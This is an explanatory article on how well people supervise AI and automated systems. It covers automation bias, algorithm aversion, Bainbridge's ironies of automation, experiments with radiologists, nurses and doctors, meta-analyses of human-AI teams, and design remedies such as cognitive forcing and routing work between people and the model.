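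In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A plant that chose supervisors for their low scores would therefore have chosen people who missed more failures. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but nobody had tested this properly.

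Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust, since someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this in a simulation with 13 family doctors and 260 consultations. A GPT-4o-based assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but doctors could see them in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Much of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred without the suggestion. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant.

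The assistant also helped. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, although the doctors without it could not look anything up. (One of the study's authors works for the assistant's maker.)

Another method is to ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and ask again. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switch to good advice, and how often people who were right resist bad advice. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a related two-part measure of whether people can tell good advice from bad and whether they act on it.

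### How a skilled supervisor can make results worse

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. An operator reviews every answer, corrects 4 of the 10 errors, and wrongly overrides 9 of the right answers. The number of cases the pair gets right is

90 + 4 − 9 = 85

which is worse than the AI alone. Yet the operator accepts 87 of the 100 answers, so their overall trust is close to the AI's true accuracy. They also have some skill at spotting errors, since they reject 40% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones. The trouble is that right answers are nine times as common. If a is the AI's accuracy, the operator raises the score only if

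(share of errors corrected) / (share of right answers overridden) > a / (1 − a)

The threshold is 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. With the better AI, the same operator would reduce accuracy from 99% to 89.5%. A supervisor therefore has to become much more selective as the AI improves, just to avoid making accuracy worse.

This calculation counts every mistake equally, but an uncorrected error might make the tank overflow, while a wrong override might only close a valve unnecessarily. In the example, the operator still reduces total harm if an uncorrected error is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong override.

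### Experiments on trusting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on both too much and too little trust in AI. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

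| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The effect may differ in size in a real clinic, where an AI would err far less often and a wrong reading would have consequences.

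A smaller study tested errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Operators seem more likely to miss an automated system's failures after it has performed well for a long time. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. Those who only had to watch the engines noticed nearly all of the failures, which suggests that the others missed failures partly because they were busy with other tasks.

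People also follow bad advice from one another. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when they have more trouble verifying its output.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot handled intake before patients saw a specialist, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but weaker evidence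 that they would have caught its mistakes, because the tests did not look separately at cases in which it was wrong.

### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an experiment they published in *npj Digital Medicine* that June. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past cases from intensive care and rate their concern for each patient. Participants worked under four conditions:

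- without AI
- with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- with notes from the AI marking the relevant vital signs
- with both the prediction and the notes

Participants performed well when they had high concern for patients who later had an emergency and low concern for the others. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. If the score is the gap in concern between the two kinds of patient, a drop of more than 100% means that participants worried more about patients who did not have an emergency than about those who did. This fits the reported finding that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

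Nurses working alone easily handled some of the cases that the AI got wrong. The two should have complemented each other, but the nurses lost their advantage on these cases when they saw the AI's misleading predictions. Further analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and colleagues don't attribute the result to laziness or to a deliberate choice to let the AI decide.

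Most participants were students, and none had a real patient who could get worse while they hesitated. Even so, the results illustrate how an average can hide rare failures. For example, an AI might make 95% of its predictions as well as in the best cases and 5% as badly as in the worst (these proportions are invented). If performance rises by 60% with the good predictions and falls by 108% with the bad ones, the average is still a gain of about 52%.

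### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge, a British psychologist, knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested people's tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which they named algorithm aversion. In one experiment, people had to forecast how well students would do on a business course, and could stake their pay on either their own forecasts or those of a more accurate statistical model. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model at work chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen it make forecasts, including some bad ones. Many rejected the model even after seeing it do better than they did.

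Trusting a model less after seeing it make a mistake is reasonable, but these participants lost less confidence in themselves after seeing their own mistakes. The results are compatible with those on automation bias because people in the forecasting experiment saw how each forecast turned out. Radiologists reading mammograms usually don't learn straight away that the AI was wrong, so they have less reason to lose trust in it.

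Undertrust may also have affected doctors who used GPT-4. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Two possible explanations, which the trial did not test, are that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression or asked the model the wrong questions.

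### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
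|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the stronger of the two would usually have done better alone. In one experiment, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and the combination scored 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would mean that human supervisors add least where the AI most outperforms them.

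The loss occurred in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as radiologists and control-room operators often do. In tasks such as writing text or making images, the average effect was a gain of 0.19, which was not statistically significant.

In the earlier face-matching experiments reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI help also never outperformed the AI alone. Nover and colleagues (2025) compared triage nurses' and a model's predictions of which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. According to epocrates, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

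The experiments may make human–AI combinations look worse than they would be in practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. An operator who works with an AI for years has more chances to learn how it behaves, provided somebody tells them when it was wrong.

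### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Designers often automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable. They then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something that rarely changes. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

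Bainbridge called supervising a computer's decisions "an impossible task". A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. But if the designers chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle which decisions to accept.

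Taking over is just as difficult. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators who only monitor also lack a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

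Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills. The most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

Many airlines share this fear about their pilots but have little data on it. Medicine has one direct measurement, from a study by Budzyń and colleagues that Sánchez describes. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI was introduced, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after, when they were using AI in other examinations. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could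 explain the drop. It also can't show whether any loss of skill would last.

### What a human supervisor can be expected to catch

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and describes three roles for people. Someone *in the loop* approves each decision, someone *on the loop* watches and steps in when necessary, and someone *over the loop* sets goals and reviews overall results.

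Automation bias is the main threat to a person in the loop, and Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to a person on the loop. A person over the loop can't stop an individual accident but can find problems that don't show up in individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time had no good way to discover this.

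Safety engineers should therefore be careful about how much credit they give a supervisor. HSE's rule of thumb that an operator fails one time in ten applies to someone answering an alarm. An alarm signals a possible problem, but an AI's error often looks like any other answer. The supervisor in the worked example corrects four errors in ten, which reduces the errors that get through by a factor of only 1.7.

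The problem may be worse with AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's finished output misses many errors, and that someone has to assess its actions while it works. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain that kind of monitoring.

Morey and colleagues criticise Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and a widely used American framework for calling for human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's judgement. They want organisations to test people and AI together, in separate cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. These tests would at least show how many of the AI's errors a supervisor catches.

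### Showing confidence, alternatives or explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together. One likely reason is that an AI's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which answers are wrong, so it does little to help operators decide which ones to check.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, the rise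 of 5.3 points was not statistically significant, so people had mainly learned to adopt the model's correct answers.

Explanations have had similar results. In the nurse study, annotations showing the relevant vital signs barely changed the effect of a misleading prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) says that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else. Explanations also made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

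Berger and colleagues think that explanations work only when people can find out whether the AI was right. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. In studies that gave both, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. No study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. In safety-critical work, feedback is often slow or missing.

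### Training and deciding before the AI

People can still trust AI too much after general training about it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model's normal suggestions. The others got suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the first group. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

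Letting people experience failures is more promising. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced some of the aid's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. This approach is limited because, as Bainbridge had pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. She recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems and letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift.

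A different remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most, which suggests that busy staff might look for ways around them.

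*Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) objects that many such measures assume people know the limits of their own knowledge. An operator's independent judgement is also of little use if the operator is much worse than the AI at the task, and in an emergency there may be no time to form one. When there is time, forming one also keeps the operator in practice.

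### Changing who decides

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In those experiments, the two together performed 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

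Xu and colleagues sent each question to either the model or people, depending on how confident the model and the people were. This routing scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have scored about 78%. The routing missed most of those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

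They also split questions into smaller parts and gave people the parts the model was unsure about. Accuracy on hard questions about long texts rose by 25 points, but accuracy at detecting deception did not improve. In the deception task, people had to judge whether somebody in a conversation was deceiving the others, but the parts they were given tended to be about the subject of the conversation.

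Giving people a little control can reduce algorithm aversion. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that about a third of people chose a forecasting model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them slightly. A tight limit on adjustments keeps most of the model's accuracy, but it prevents an operator from correcting a large error.

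Some systems decide individual cases without a person. Sánchez cites a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an AI looked for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it. This avoids automation bias in individual decisions, but somebody still has to audit the results, and nobody catches mistakes in individual cases.

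In other systems, people supply information and the AI combines it. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial of CONCERN, which uses patterns in nurses' records to warn that a patient may be getting worse. Patients monitored with it had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, and their hospital stays were more than half a day shorter on average. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, perhaps because staff recognised their decline sooner. Nurses' observations shape CONCERN's warnings, whereas the nurses in Morey's experiment could only react to a prediction the AI had already made.
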